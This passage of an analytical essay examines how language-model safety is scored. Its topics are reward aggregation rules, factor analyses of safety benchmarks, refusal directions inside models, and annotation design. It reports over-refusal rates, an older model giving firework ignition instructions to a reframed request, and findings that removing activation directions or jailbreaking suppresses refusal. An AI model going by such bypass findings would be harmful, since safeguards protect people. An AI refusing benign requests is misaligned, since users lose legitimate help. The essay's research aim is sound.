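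Rule Based Rewards scored 2.7 percentage points worse than the human data on safety and 12.3 points better on over-refusal. Mu and colleagues combine the percentages for safety and for avoiding over-refusal into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 97.1 for Rule Based Rewards and 91.7 for the human data. F1 is an aggregation rule that weights the two kinds of failure equally. The language model trained only on helpfulness scores 95.8, above the human data, even though it produced the most unsafe responses. A developer who considers one unsafe response worse than ten refusals would rank all three differently.

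The first language model trained on the human data also refused every safe request in the evaluation. This had little to do with human judgement; too few of the comparisons ranked a refusal below another response. The researchers added such comparisons by hand, but the corrected dataset may still not be the best that annotators could provide. On a harder set of unsafe requests from real users, three automated graders rated the human-data version safer, with about 99% of its responses acceptable, compared with 95–96% for Rule Based Rewards.

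#### Do the weights measure anything?

The weights depend on the reward model they are added to. Suppose a more cautious reward model gives the polite refusal 2.0, the judgemental refusal 1.0 and the phishing email −0.5. The order is already right and every gap is at least 1, so the hinge loss is zero with both weights at zero. The rule-based part of the reward then gives the email 0, whereas it gave −3.5 with the helpfulness model, even though the email, the policy and the grader's answers are the same.

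This looks like interpretational confounding, in which the meaning of a formative construct shifts with the outcome used to estimate its weights. The comparison is fair for the rule-based part alone. If a developer used that part as a safety score, say to monitor a chatbot after release, the score's meaning would depend on the faults of another model. A weight of zero on disallowed content would mean only that the other model already penalised it enough, not that the content is harmless.

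Confounding is less of a problem for the total reward. Its target is the ranking that the policy requires, which stays the same when the reward model changes, and the weights are corrections that bring the total closer to that ranking. Because they are the weights of a composite, they should change when the developer tunes them to a new target, so confounding is a danger only if someone interprets them or moves them to another system.

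Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for the ideal class to −1 for the disallowed class. Fixed weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones, though sometimes to higher safety. Their advantage is that they mean the same thing across systems. Their influence still depends on the scale of the other reward, so the researchers tried both the original values and values ten times as large.

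### Products and gates

In 2025, OpenAI switched from adding a safety score to the reward to multiplying the reward by it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to limit what a response contains instead of deciding whether to refuse a request. The older o3 had given full instructions for igniting a firework compound remotely when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information was worded slightly differently and sounded malicious.

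The reward is r = h × s. The safety score s is 1 for a response that complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and a refusal can earn some of it by explaining itself and offering safe alternatives. Here are some invented scores for the firework request:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
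|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Curt refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives the full instructions a total of zero, however helpful they are, because their safety score is zero. The response with slightly too much detail has a safety score above zero, so its extra helpfulness still gives it a higher total than the safe overview. A developer who wants strict compliance has to make sure that borderline violations get safety scores low enough to prevent this.

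In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training made a language model safer than refusal training did on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. They reported safety separately and averaged helpfulness only over safe responses, which gives more information than averaging the product of each response's safety and helpfulness scores.

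The safety score measures compliance with a specification for the prompt's category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, so it could miss problems that belong to another category. A question about ibuprofen and lithium would probably not fall under privacy, so naming Helen Marsh might not lower the score unless the specification for the question's category also covers disclosures.

A gate is stricter than a product because it withholds the reward altogether unless some condition holds. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, use gates to train language models that take both images and text. The model has to label the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe before it answers. The reward is

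R = G × (0.5 × R_tag + 0.5 × R_behaviour).

The gate G is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The tag reward is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, the tag reward is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. The behaviour reward is 1 if the label for the combination is right and the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. A wrong label for the combination therefore makes the whole reward 0.

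This reward depends on how the model labels the request and whether it refuses, so despite its name, it doesn't measure the safety of the response. A list of keywords such as "sorry" and "cannot" determines whether the model refused, so an answer that began "Sorry to hear that" might count as a refusal. If the lithium question came with a harmless picture, a model that labeled everything correctly and then disclosed Helen Marsh's diagnosis would get the maximum reward of 1.

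The reward can still be useful for teaching a model when to refuse. SafeGRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's safety score on one set of attacks from 88.1 to 99.6, while its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 27.0% to 24.3%. An earlier method raised the safety score to 96.3 but also raised that refusal rate to 98.3%. Rong and colleagues had GPT-5 rate each request from 0 to 10 and discarded anything between 3 and 7, so they trained only on clear cases. Their reward therefore provides little information about where the boundary for refusal should lie.

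### Five rules applied to the same answers

Suppose a grader scores three answers to the lithium question from 0 (bad) to 1 (good):

| Answer | Sound advice | Privacy | Warmth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming: recommends ibuprofen every day with no warning | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt: correct, but scolding and muddled | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chatty: correct and kind, but mentions that an unnamed local teacher takes lithium | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

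The developer can combine these scores in at least five ways:

| Aggregation rule | Charming | Blunt | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum of all four scores | 3.05 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Any violation: unsafe if advice or privacy is below 0.5 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Worst case: the lower of advice and privacy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Product of all four scores | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Gate: average of warmth and clarity, or 0 if there is a violation | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

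Under the linear sum, good style makes up for advice that could poison the user, so the charming answer scores higher than the blunt one. Every other rule ranks the charming answer last, but these rules differ on the other two. The worst-case rule ranks the blunt answer first because its privacy is perfect, while the product and the gate score the chatty answer much higher. The any-violation rule scores the blunt and chatty answers equally.

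Doubling the weight on advice puts the blunt answer ahead, by 3.4 to 3.1. But if the developer then adds two more questions about style, and the charming answer scores 1 on each while the blunt one scores 0.3, the charming answer leads again, by 5.1 to 4.0. Rule Based Rewards reduce this danger by fitting the weights to examples that include disallowed content. The class probabilities also help, because they are products of propositions and can be given a large penalty of their own.

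Averages of test results have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues tested an older method that trains a language model to refuse without reasoning. On their smallest model, the method lowered the average of the four failure rates from 48.2% to 43.9%, even though refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 83.6%.

If the four scores all measured one trait, summing them would be the natural choice because their errors would partly cancel. Taking the lowest score would make the result depend on whichever measurement had the largest error. The other rules make sense only if the scores measure different things, and each fits a different definition of safety. The any-violation rule fits if safety means policy compliance, while expected harm requires a sum over harms only, excluding warmth.

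Strict rules are also sensitive to false alarms. If a grader wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time in each of 19 categories, independently, an any-violation rule will flag 32% of harmless responses as unsafe. Most of these errors would barely change a sum, which is an advantage when the graders are unreliable.

### Rubrics and policies read at run time

Rubric-based rewards give each prompt its own list of scored criteria, and a grader model checks which ones a response meets. They resemble Rule Based Rewards, but people or another language model write the criteria and usually set the points directly. A rubric for the lithium question might award 5 points for warning about toxicity, 3 for suggesting paracetamol and 2 for mentioning a pharmacist, and deduct 4 for disclosing personal information. The lithium response does all four, so it would get 6 points. A response that gave only the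 warning would get 5.

The developer could fix this by deducting 10 points for the disclosure or by making it a gate. Making sure the rubric includes the criterion at all is harder, since someone writing a rubric about drug interactions may not think of privacy. Separate rubrics also mean that 6 points on one prompt and 6 on another need not represent the same level of safety. This matters little in training methods such as the one behind SafeGRPO, which compare responses only with others to the same prompt, but it matters more when a developer averages rubric scores across prompts and calls the result the safety of a language model.

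Developers can also give a classifier the written policy along with each response. Sparrow's rule model took the text of a rule as input, OpenAI's graders are given descriptions of its policies, and the safe-completion method filters some of its training data using a judge with access to the specification. If the developer later bans hidden instructions to AI agents, the classifier can apply the new rule without retraining. It can also rescore old responses so that every label measures compliance with the same policy.

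How well this works depends on whether the classifier follows the text it reads. Mu and colleagues found that language models answer narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. This is a practical reason to split a policy into components, even if the developer wants only one verdict. The developer still needs human labels, because the researchers had to check each grading prompt against hand-labeled responses and revise it, often several times, before it was accurate enough to use.

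## Statistical tests of whether safety is one dimension

Three studies from 2026 tested whether safety benchmarks measure a single trait, which would justify adding up their scores. They estimated dimensionality, the number of latent variables (also called dimensions or factors) needed to explain how indicators vary together. In all three, the subjects were language models and the items were test prompts, so the results provide little evidence about what makes a single response unsafe.

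### Eight benchmarks and at least two factors

The broadest study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Of the other three, OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers benign requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA tests whether its answers are true, and Health-ORSC tests how it handles harm that depends on context.

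The researchers fitted a separate two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 language models that had a valid score for every prompt. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69% but scored 0.88 on a common fit index, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Three factors explained 77% and scored 0.97, but no solution met the standard for close fit on a second index.

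The first factor is "refusal strictness". Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (correlation 0.89). Both scores correlated negatively with performance on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), which tests whether models answer benign requests, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more benign ones. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to strictness (correlation 0.01). It combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which is nominally a test of refusal, so a benchmark's label may not match what it measures.

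The evidence for the third factor, contextual harm, is weaker. It rests on a correlation of 0.58 between Health-ORSC and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Only these two of the eight benchmarks score responses by matching strings of text. A language model that words its refusals unusually could lose points on both, so the scoring method may explain part of the correlation.

A second analysis fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the individual prompts and used them to predict the responses of language models left out of the fitting. The third dimension improved the predictions by less than half as much as the second, and the fourth by less than a sixth as much. The researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three dimensions, but both analyses clearly reject a single dimension.

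### Several dimensions within HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the results of one benchmark. They began with four datasets that seemed to target this tendency, all from Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth was HarmBench, where 81 language models passed 67% of the time on 398 usable prompts. Of these prompts, 199 are direct requests ("standard"), 99 embed the request in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

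The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted IRT models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual response. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, and a model with three dimensions, one for each type of prompt, did better at 0.258. These scores are equivalent to typical probabilities of 72% and 77% for the actual response. The three-dimensional model did better in all five random splits of the data. A model with seven dimensions, one for each harm topic, scored 0.255.

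Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.634. The one-dimensional model, which also allows prompts to differ in difficulty, still achieved 83% of the three-dimensional model's improvement over that baseline.

Stewart and colleagues also report a log-loss of 0.470 for a one-dimensional, two-parameter model, but this figure makes one dimension look worse than it is. The Rasch model fit the training data better, which shouldn't happen because it is a special case of the two-parameter model. The fitting procedure probably failed to find the best two-parameter solution. The figure of 0.322 is a fairer comparison and comes from a different model, which gives each prompt a minimum probability of passing.

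Much of the separation between the dimensions comes from the copyright prompts. The standard and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.785, but the copyright dimension correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised during training. When they removed the copyright prompts, two dimensions still predicted better than one in every split, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This small difference is weak evidence for a second dimension, because the one-dimensional model was again a two-parameter model.

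#### Differences between developers

Their other test was for differential item functioning (DIF) between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The researchers sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of overall ability and compared them within each band. They flagged 13 prompts, using a cutoff at which 95% of simulated datasets without DIF would have no flags. When they matched the models on a separate ability for each type of prompt, only one flag remained.

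When a score combines different abilities, comparing models with equal scores can flag some prompts as favoring one developer's model. Suppose a test has 100 standard prompts and 100 copyright prompts. One developer's model passes 90 standard and 60 copyright prompts, and another's passes 60 standard and 90 copyright prompts. Their totals are equal, so the first model seems to have an unexplained advantage on standard prompts. That advantage disappears if we compare the first model only with models that also pass 90 standard prompts.

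However, Stewart and colleagues caution that this may not be the whole explanation. They estimated each separate ability from the same prompts they were testing, so matching on that ability could hide a real difference between developers in that area. The differences also persist under a looser cutoff, which flagged 94 of the 398 prompts with a single score and 50 with separate scores, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

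### One dominant dimension across ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concluded instead that safety is "primarily unidimensional". They used MultiJail, which has 315 adversarial prompts in ten languages and covers 18 kinds of harm. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 61 language model configurations, producing about 1.9 million responses, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether each response was safe.

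The researchers' main evidence for a single dimension is the ratio of the first two eigenvalues, which measure how much variance lies along each successive dimension. The first was 7.37 times the second, well above their threshold of 3. They infer that language models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism.

But a high ratio doesn't rule out a second dimension. Suppose language models take two privacy tests and two violence tests, and their scores correlate at 0.9 between tests of the same harm and 0.7 between tests of different harms. The first two eigenvalues are then 3.3 and 0.5, a ratio of 6.6. Yet one tetrad is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.32, so a single trait with independent errors can't explain the scores. The privacy and violence traits in this example correlate at 0.78, about the same as the standard and contextual dimensions of HarmBench. The two studies could therefore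 have reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

A better argument for one dimension is that the correlations left after Zhang and colleagues fitted it were small. They averaged 0.027 between prompts about the same kind of harm and 0.004 between prompts about different kinds, both far below 0.2, the usual level for concern. However, the kinds of harm that were hardest to refuse were only moderately consistent across configurations (0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), so some differences may be specific to each kind of harm.

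The sample is also effectively smaller than 61, because the configurations are variants of 16 language models with different settings for randomness, and variants of the same model had nearly identical abilities. Four of the 16 models were versions of xAI's Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe responses between 5.3% and 28.1% of the time, compared with about 3% for DeepSeek's. If one family does worse on every kind of harm, all the harms will correlate across the sample.

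On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, and Zhang and colleagues call the case for one dimension borderline. But they collected only one response per XSafety prompt. In their simulation of data with a single true dimension, the first component captured 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. The lower ratio may therefore be partly due to noise.

### Why the results differ

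The most important difference is that a language model could get a perfect score on MultiJail by refusing every prompt, including the 45 of 315 that GPT-5.2 rated as benign or mostly benign. The dominant dimension in MultiJail may therefore be the refusal strictness that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found, which also predicts over-refusal. The negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard is consistent with this, since one dimension can raise some scores and lower others. The other dimensions appeared in benchmarks that measure something besides refusal, such as truthfulness or memorisation.

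A study can't find a dimension if its prompts don't vary along it. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts in five safety datasets by meaning. It found six clusters, which the datasets covered very unevenly, with one concentrating on privacy and another on self-harm. The clusters show that the prompts differ in topic, but not that models' abilities differ across those topics.

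Using several languages should make a single dimension harder to find. Zhang and colleagues report that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. One dimension still dominated, which counts in favour of their conclusion.

The choice of judge could make safety look either more or less like one dimension. If each benchmark has its own judge, differences between judges can look like differences between abilities. If one judge scores everything and penalizes a particular model's style, that model will lose points on every harm, which makes scores for different harms correlate. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised the measured failure rate by 3.8 percentage points for one Grok configuration but by 0.8 for a DeepSeek one.

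The sample of language models matters too, since mixing well-trained and poorly trained models tends to produce a strong general dimension. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) avoids this by analysing variants of one base model at a time, each prompted or further trained to bring out particular behavioural traits. It found the same three factors in all three base models, with 73 to 89 variants of each. However, the traits were not limited to safety.

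A general dimension can coexist with specific ones. In the four-test example, a general trait could account for 70% of the variance in each score, a trait specific to privacy or violence for 20%, and error for 10%. These shares give exactly the correlations of 0.9 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the general part, and Stewart and colleagues the specific parts. The general part may be enough for a rough ranking of language models, but a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot will disclose diagnoses also needs the part specific to privacy.

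### Refusal inside language models

Zhang and colleagues say that research on the internals of language models independently validates their result. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers call the average difference between the activations for requests it refuses and those for requests it answers a refusal "direction". According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it caused refusals of benign ones.

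*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime and requests too incomplete to answer, in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 2, the typical similarity between the directions for different categories was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated.

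Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. In Gemma 2, each raised refusals to at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of benign ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced: some led to moral judgements, while others made the model emphasise that it isn't human. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal at weaker settings.

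Removing directions gives a clearer result. Gemma 2 complied with at most 14% of the harmful requests it had previously refused when researchers removed the direction for a single category, and with 81% when they removed one calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core and category-specific features, which resembles a general trait with specific ones. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026) treats the existence of category-specific directions as established.

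Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that a language model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the harm directions for English and for Indian languages had a similarity of about 0.90 to each other, but at most 0.10 to the change in activations that accompanied refusal.

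Language models may also differ in what triggers a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo-3 but on broader moral content in Llama 3.1. The contrast is tentative because the main causal test covered only OLMo-3, with 42 pairs of requests.

None of this validates a factor analysis, because a direction describes how one language model works, while a factor describes how models differ from one another. If every model had a single refusal mechanism, but privacy violations triggered it easily in some models and violence triggered it easily in others, a factor analysis would find two dimensions. It would find only one if each model had a separate mechanism for every harm, but developers who invested more in safety training strengthened all of them.

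### Whether a composite of opposed scores is incoherent

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* argues that averaging negatively correlated benchmarks makes little sense, because part of the signal they share cancels out. The researchers ranked language models by their average score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to recover that ranking from 25 well-chosen prompts. The recovered ranking correlated at 0.79 with the full one. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing benign requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96. They warn that estimating an incoherent composite more efficiently does not make it coherent.

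This argument presupposes a reflective model. If all three benchmarks are indicators of one trait, an indicator with a negative loading has to be reversed before it is added to the others. But the trait here is strictness, so the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety. Here are three invented language models:

| Language model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests answered | Average | Average with benign score reversed |
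|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 100 |
| Usually tells them apart | 90% | 90% | 90 | 50 |
| Answers nearly everything | 10% | 100% | 55 | 5 |

The reversed average is an excellent measure of how readily a language model refuses, but it ranks a useless model first. Although the researchers describe the reversal as "correcting the composite", they don't recommend the reversed average as a measure of overall safety. They advise evaluators to report the separate abilities.

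On a formative view, the ordinary average can be coherent even when its components correlate negatively, because it weighs them against each other. For example, cheaper flats may be farther from work, so rent and travel costs correlate negatively. Adding them still gives the total cost, which is what someone choosing a flat wants to know. Reversing the sign of travel costs before adding would make the two components correlate positively, but the sum would then measure how central the flat is.

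The weights set the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones. In the table, the model that refuses everything scores higher than the one that usually tells the two kinds of request apart only if refusing harmful requests has more than nine times the weight of answering benign ones. A developer can defend or reject that weighting, but the correlation between the two scores doesn't show whether it is right.

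A simpler explanation for the ordinary average's weaker recovery is that negatively correlated scores partly cancel when added, while their errors do not. Suppose two scores each have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is error, and they correlate at −0.7. Their sum has a variance of 0.6, and a third of that is error. If one score is reversed, the sum has a variance of 3.4, and only 6% of that is error. A composite that weighs competing qualities against each other therefore needs more prompts to rank language models with the same precision, but this doesn't make the composite incoherent.

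The objection to an unweighted average of all eight benchmarks is stronger. Five of them test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal. A language model that gained 10 points on each of the five and lost 30 on OR-Bench-Hard would raise its average by 2.5 points. Nobody chose this weighting; it depends on how many benchmarks of each kind happened to be in the suite. The researchers say that any combined score encodes "a substantive choice about how these outcomes should be valued", which is close to the formative position. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety, but not that it can show that one model is safer than another on a particular attribute.

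### The missing study of individual responses

A non-exhaustive search of papers from 2025 onward found no factor analysis of harm-category labels on individual responses or of reward-model scores.

The nearest evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), which uses regression to predict how harmful people rate different prompts, based on the prompts' features. Features such as child harm and self-harm raised the predicted rating, while psychological and social harm had negative coefficients. These coefficients resemble the weights of a formative model with an outcome. But the regression assumes that the features contribute to perceived harmfulness, so it can't test whether a reflective model would fit better. The ratings are also of prompts rather than responses.

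Correlations between harm categories depend on how researchers collected the responses, so the low or negative correlations between most categories in PKU-SafeRLHF are not clear evidence against a single trait. If each prompt targets one of three harms equally often, and 60% of the responses contain only the targeted harm while the rest contain none, any two harms correlate at −0.25. In the earlier example, where half of all responses complied with a harmful request, the correlation was 0.43. A factor analysis of labels would therefore have to separate the effects of the prompts and of refusal from any tendency of the harms themselves to occur together.

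## Designing safety annotation under each view

No factor analysis of harm labels on individual responses seems to exist, so a developer writing an annotation form has to choose a measurement model without that evidence. The choice affects what to ask, how many people to ask and which questions to drop.

If one trait causes every answer, any well-worded question measures it. The developer can ask a single overall question, such as "How unsafe is this response?", or a few interchangeable versions of it. The main problem is then measurement error, which adding annotators reduces. A question that correlates poorly with the others is either very noisy or measures something else, so the developer should drop it.

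If harms make up safety, a question about one harm can't replace a missing question about another. The developer needs a complete list of harms, a separate question for each, and enough responses that contain each one. A random sample may not include enough responses with rare harms. Someone also has to set the weights and take responsibility for them, because the correlations between harms can't determine them. In *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, Muñoz (2025) similarly treats covering the whole construct as a useful check for a reflective questionnaire but mandatory for a formative one. Muñoz takes the weights from the literature and from experts, and tests for questions that overlap too much.

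### Sixteen questions and one "yes"

DICES, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2023 to study disagreement about safety, shows what a formative design looks like in practice. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and had annotators judge the chatbot's last reply. There are two versions:

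| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Annotators | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
| Annotators per conversation | 123 | 60 to 70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

Most annotation projects use three to five annotators per conversation. DICES-350 had 104, after the researchers excluded 19 others whose answers showed that they had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

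Eight of the 16 questions concern harmful content and four concern unfair bias. The others cover misinformation, political affiliation, polarising topics and endorsements of brands or celebrities. Google's TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists a column for personal information, so annotators using this form would probably have flagged the disclosure about Helen Marsh. Another column covers medical, legal, financial or relationship advice, and some annotators might have answered "yes" there too, even though the advice about ibuprofen is sound.

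An annotator's verdict on a conversation is unsafe if they answer "yes" to any question, unsure if they answer "unsure" at least once but never "yes", and safe otherwise. Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

The DICES rule is formative because one "yes" outweighs fifteen "no" answers. If all 16 questions measured one trait, a lone "yes" would be weak evidence and quite possibly a slip. Adding questions would make a reflective verdict more precise, but under the DICES rule it can only turn safe verdicts into unsafe or unsure ones, and it gives annotators more chances to say "yes" by mistake. Because one version combines 16 answers and the other 24, their overall verdicts measure different constructs under the same name. The rule also counts endorsing a soft drink as much as helping someone commit a serious crime, so the verdict can measure policy compliance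 but not expected harm.

Later users can easily overlook the rule. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict people's answers, presents DICES-990 as a single question about whether a response is unsafe for any reason. The annotators instead answered 24 narrower questions, and people might well respond differently to the broad one.

The order in which answers are combined also matters. Suppose 30 out of 100 annotators say "yes" only to misinformation, and another 30 say "yes" only to bias. Combining each person's answers first, as DICES does, gives a 60% majority for unsafe. Taking a majority on each question first gives a safe verdict, because only 30% say "yes" to each. Taking the majorities first follows the mixed model, in which annotators' answers reflect separate harms. But if the reply made a false claim about an ethnic group, the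 two sets of annotators may have noticed the same problem and labeled it differently, and combining each person's answers first would be better.

Each question also had an "other" option for safety concerns outside the list, which lets the developer check the list's coverage. If annotators chose only "other" for 5% of the cases they judged unsafe, the list would be missing the concerns in those cases. This check can't detect problems that annotators overlook, such as hidden instructions to an AI agent.

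An "unsure" answer to a named question suggests a different problem, such as a vague definition or an annotator who doesn't know whether a claim is false. The 6% figure understates how often this happened, because it leaves out "unsure" answers when any other question was answered "yes".

### Pruning deletes the wrong question

Researchers who build reflective scales routinely delete questions that correlate poorly with the rest. Suppose a developer does this to a four-question safety form. Insults, hateful content and profanity each occur in 10% of responses, and each pair correlates at 0.6. Instructions for making a weapon occur in 1% of responses, independently of the other harms. Cronbach's alpha is 0.72 for all four questions and 0.82 without the one about weapons, so the developer deletes that question. Of 1,000 responses, about ten contain weapon instructions. About eight of those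 contain none of the other harms and will count as safe on the shorter form.

The weapons question could be pruned just because weapon instructions are rare. Even if every response with weapon instructions also contained an insult, the two answers would correlate at only 0.30, because insults are ten times as common. Psychometricians have measures of association that correct for this difference in frequency, but the question would still be pruned here because the harms are independent. Most of the 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF have low or negative correlations, so pruning could remove many of them.

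On a formative view, questions that correlate too strongly with each other are candidates for deletion. If insults and hateful content nearly always occurred together, one question might cover both.

A low correlation can also mean that a question is badly worded. The developer should check this by comparing different annotators' answers to the same question. If the annotators agree about which responses contain weapon instructions, for example, that question works, even if it correlates weakly with the others. This comparison applies the reflective test to each harm separately.

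### Overall and itemized judgements compared

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, has the best recent comparison with human judges. Three doctoral candidates in the relevant field assessed each of 173 responses, spending about an hour and a half on each. They scored how workable the instructions were and how much the response added to publicly available information, then gave an overall harm score. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 and 0.77 for the two components but 0.57 for overall harm. Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on overall harm to experts weighing the components differently. Sparrow's annotators likewise agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general.

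Part of the gap may be due to wording, since the component scores had detailed definitions and the overall score had labels such as "moderate harm". The researchers also computed a composite from the components, with an alpha of 0.83, but this overstates how much the experts' own judgments agreed. The formula multiplies each expert's component scores by the severity of the request, which is the same for all three experts. If the five severity levels were equally common and the experts' own contributions were unrelated, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their composites would still correlate at 0.62.

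Itemizing also improved the verdicts of language models in a study by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, has a separate checklist for each prompt, with an average of 4.5 harms and a set of exemptions for each. A response is unsafe if it triggers at least one item and no exemption applies. The researchers compared three language models' verdicts with human labels for 236 responses:

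| Judge | General safety prompt | Written policy for the category | Checklist for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |

Hy3 also wrote the checklists, which may have helped it, but the other two judges improved too. The written policy made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from working out in advance what a violation would look like for a particular prompt.

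Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found a smaller effect. A language model judged responses to HarmBench requests either as a whole or claim by claim, where one harmful claim made the whole response harmful. It labeled 13.6% of responses harmful when judging them as a whole and 10.7% when judging claim by claim. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its structure had a larger effect, shifting the harmful rate for one tested model by as much as 20.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which format was more accurate.

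Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't guarantee a good measure either. In the *SciHazard* study, adding safety disclaimers to harmful responses reduced their scores by 54% on StrongReject, an older metric with separate components, although the harmful content was unchanged.

### Who sets the list and the weights

Annotators who answer a single overall question, as in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, supply their own weights. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues recovered such weights from overall verdicts in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). In one test, they told GPT-4o to play an annotator who considers weapons safe and another who considers drugs safe. Simple models fitted to the verdicts correctly identified which topic each annotator ignored. These models assume that a feature of the text can only make it less safe, so their success doesn't test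 the formative view. But it suggests that a developer who asks only the overall question lets the choice of annotators determine the safety policy.

In DICES-350, the crowd's majority verdict differed from that of Google's trust and safety experts on 34% of conversations. Ordinary conversations might produce less disagreement, since the researchers deliberately balanced safe and unsafe ones. The experts but not the crowd called 30% of the conversations unsafe, while the crowd but not the experts called 4% unsafe. Random error would not produce such a one-sided split. On a reflective view, at least one group is biased, whereas on a formative view, the groups may be counting different harms or weighting them differently.

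*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) discusses what each kind of label captures and when to rely on it. Experts who write the guidelines are well placed to judge policy compliance, but not what the public finds acceptable.

Basing the list on public standards limits one company's influence but doesn't remove it. DiagSafe started with 204 provisions from sources in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere. A language model merged them into draft labels, and safety specialists revised the draft and removed labels they considered irrelevant, which left 84. The list therefore still depends on the specialists' judgment, and the paper acknowledges that the list may miss rare, new or local harms.

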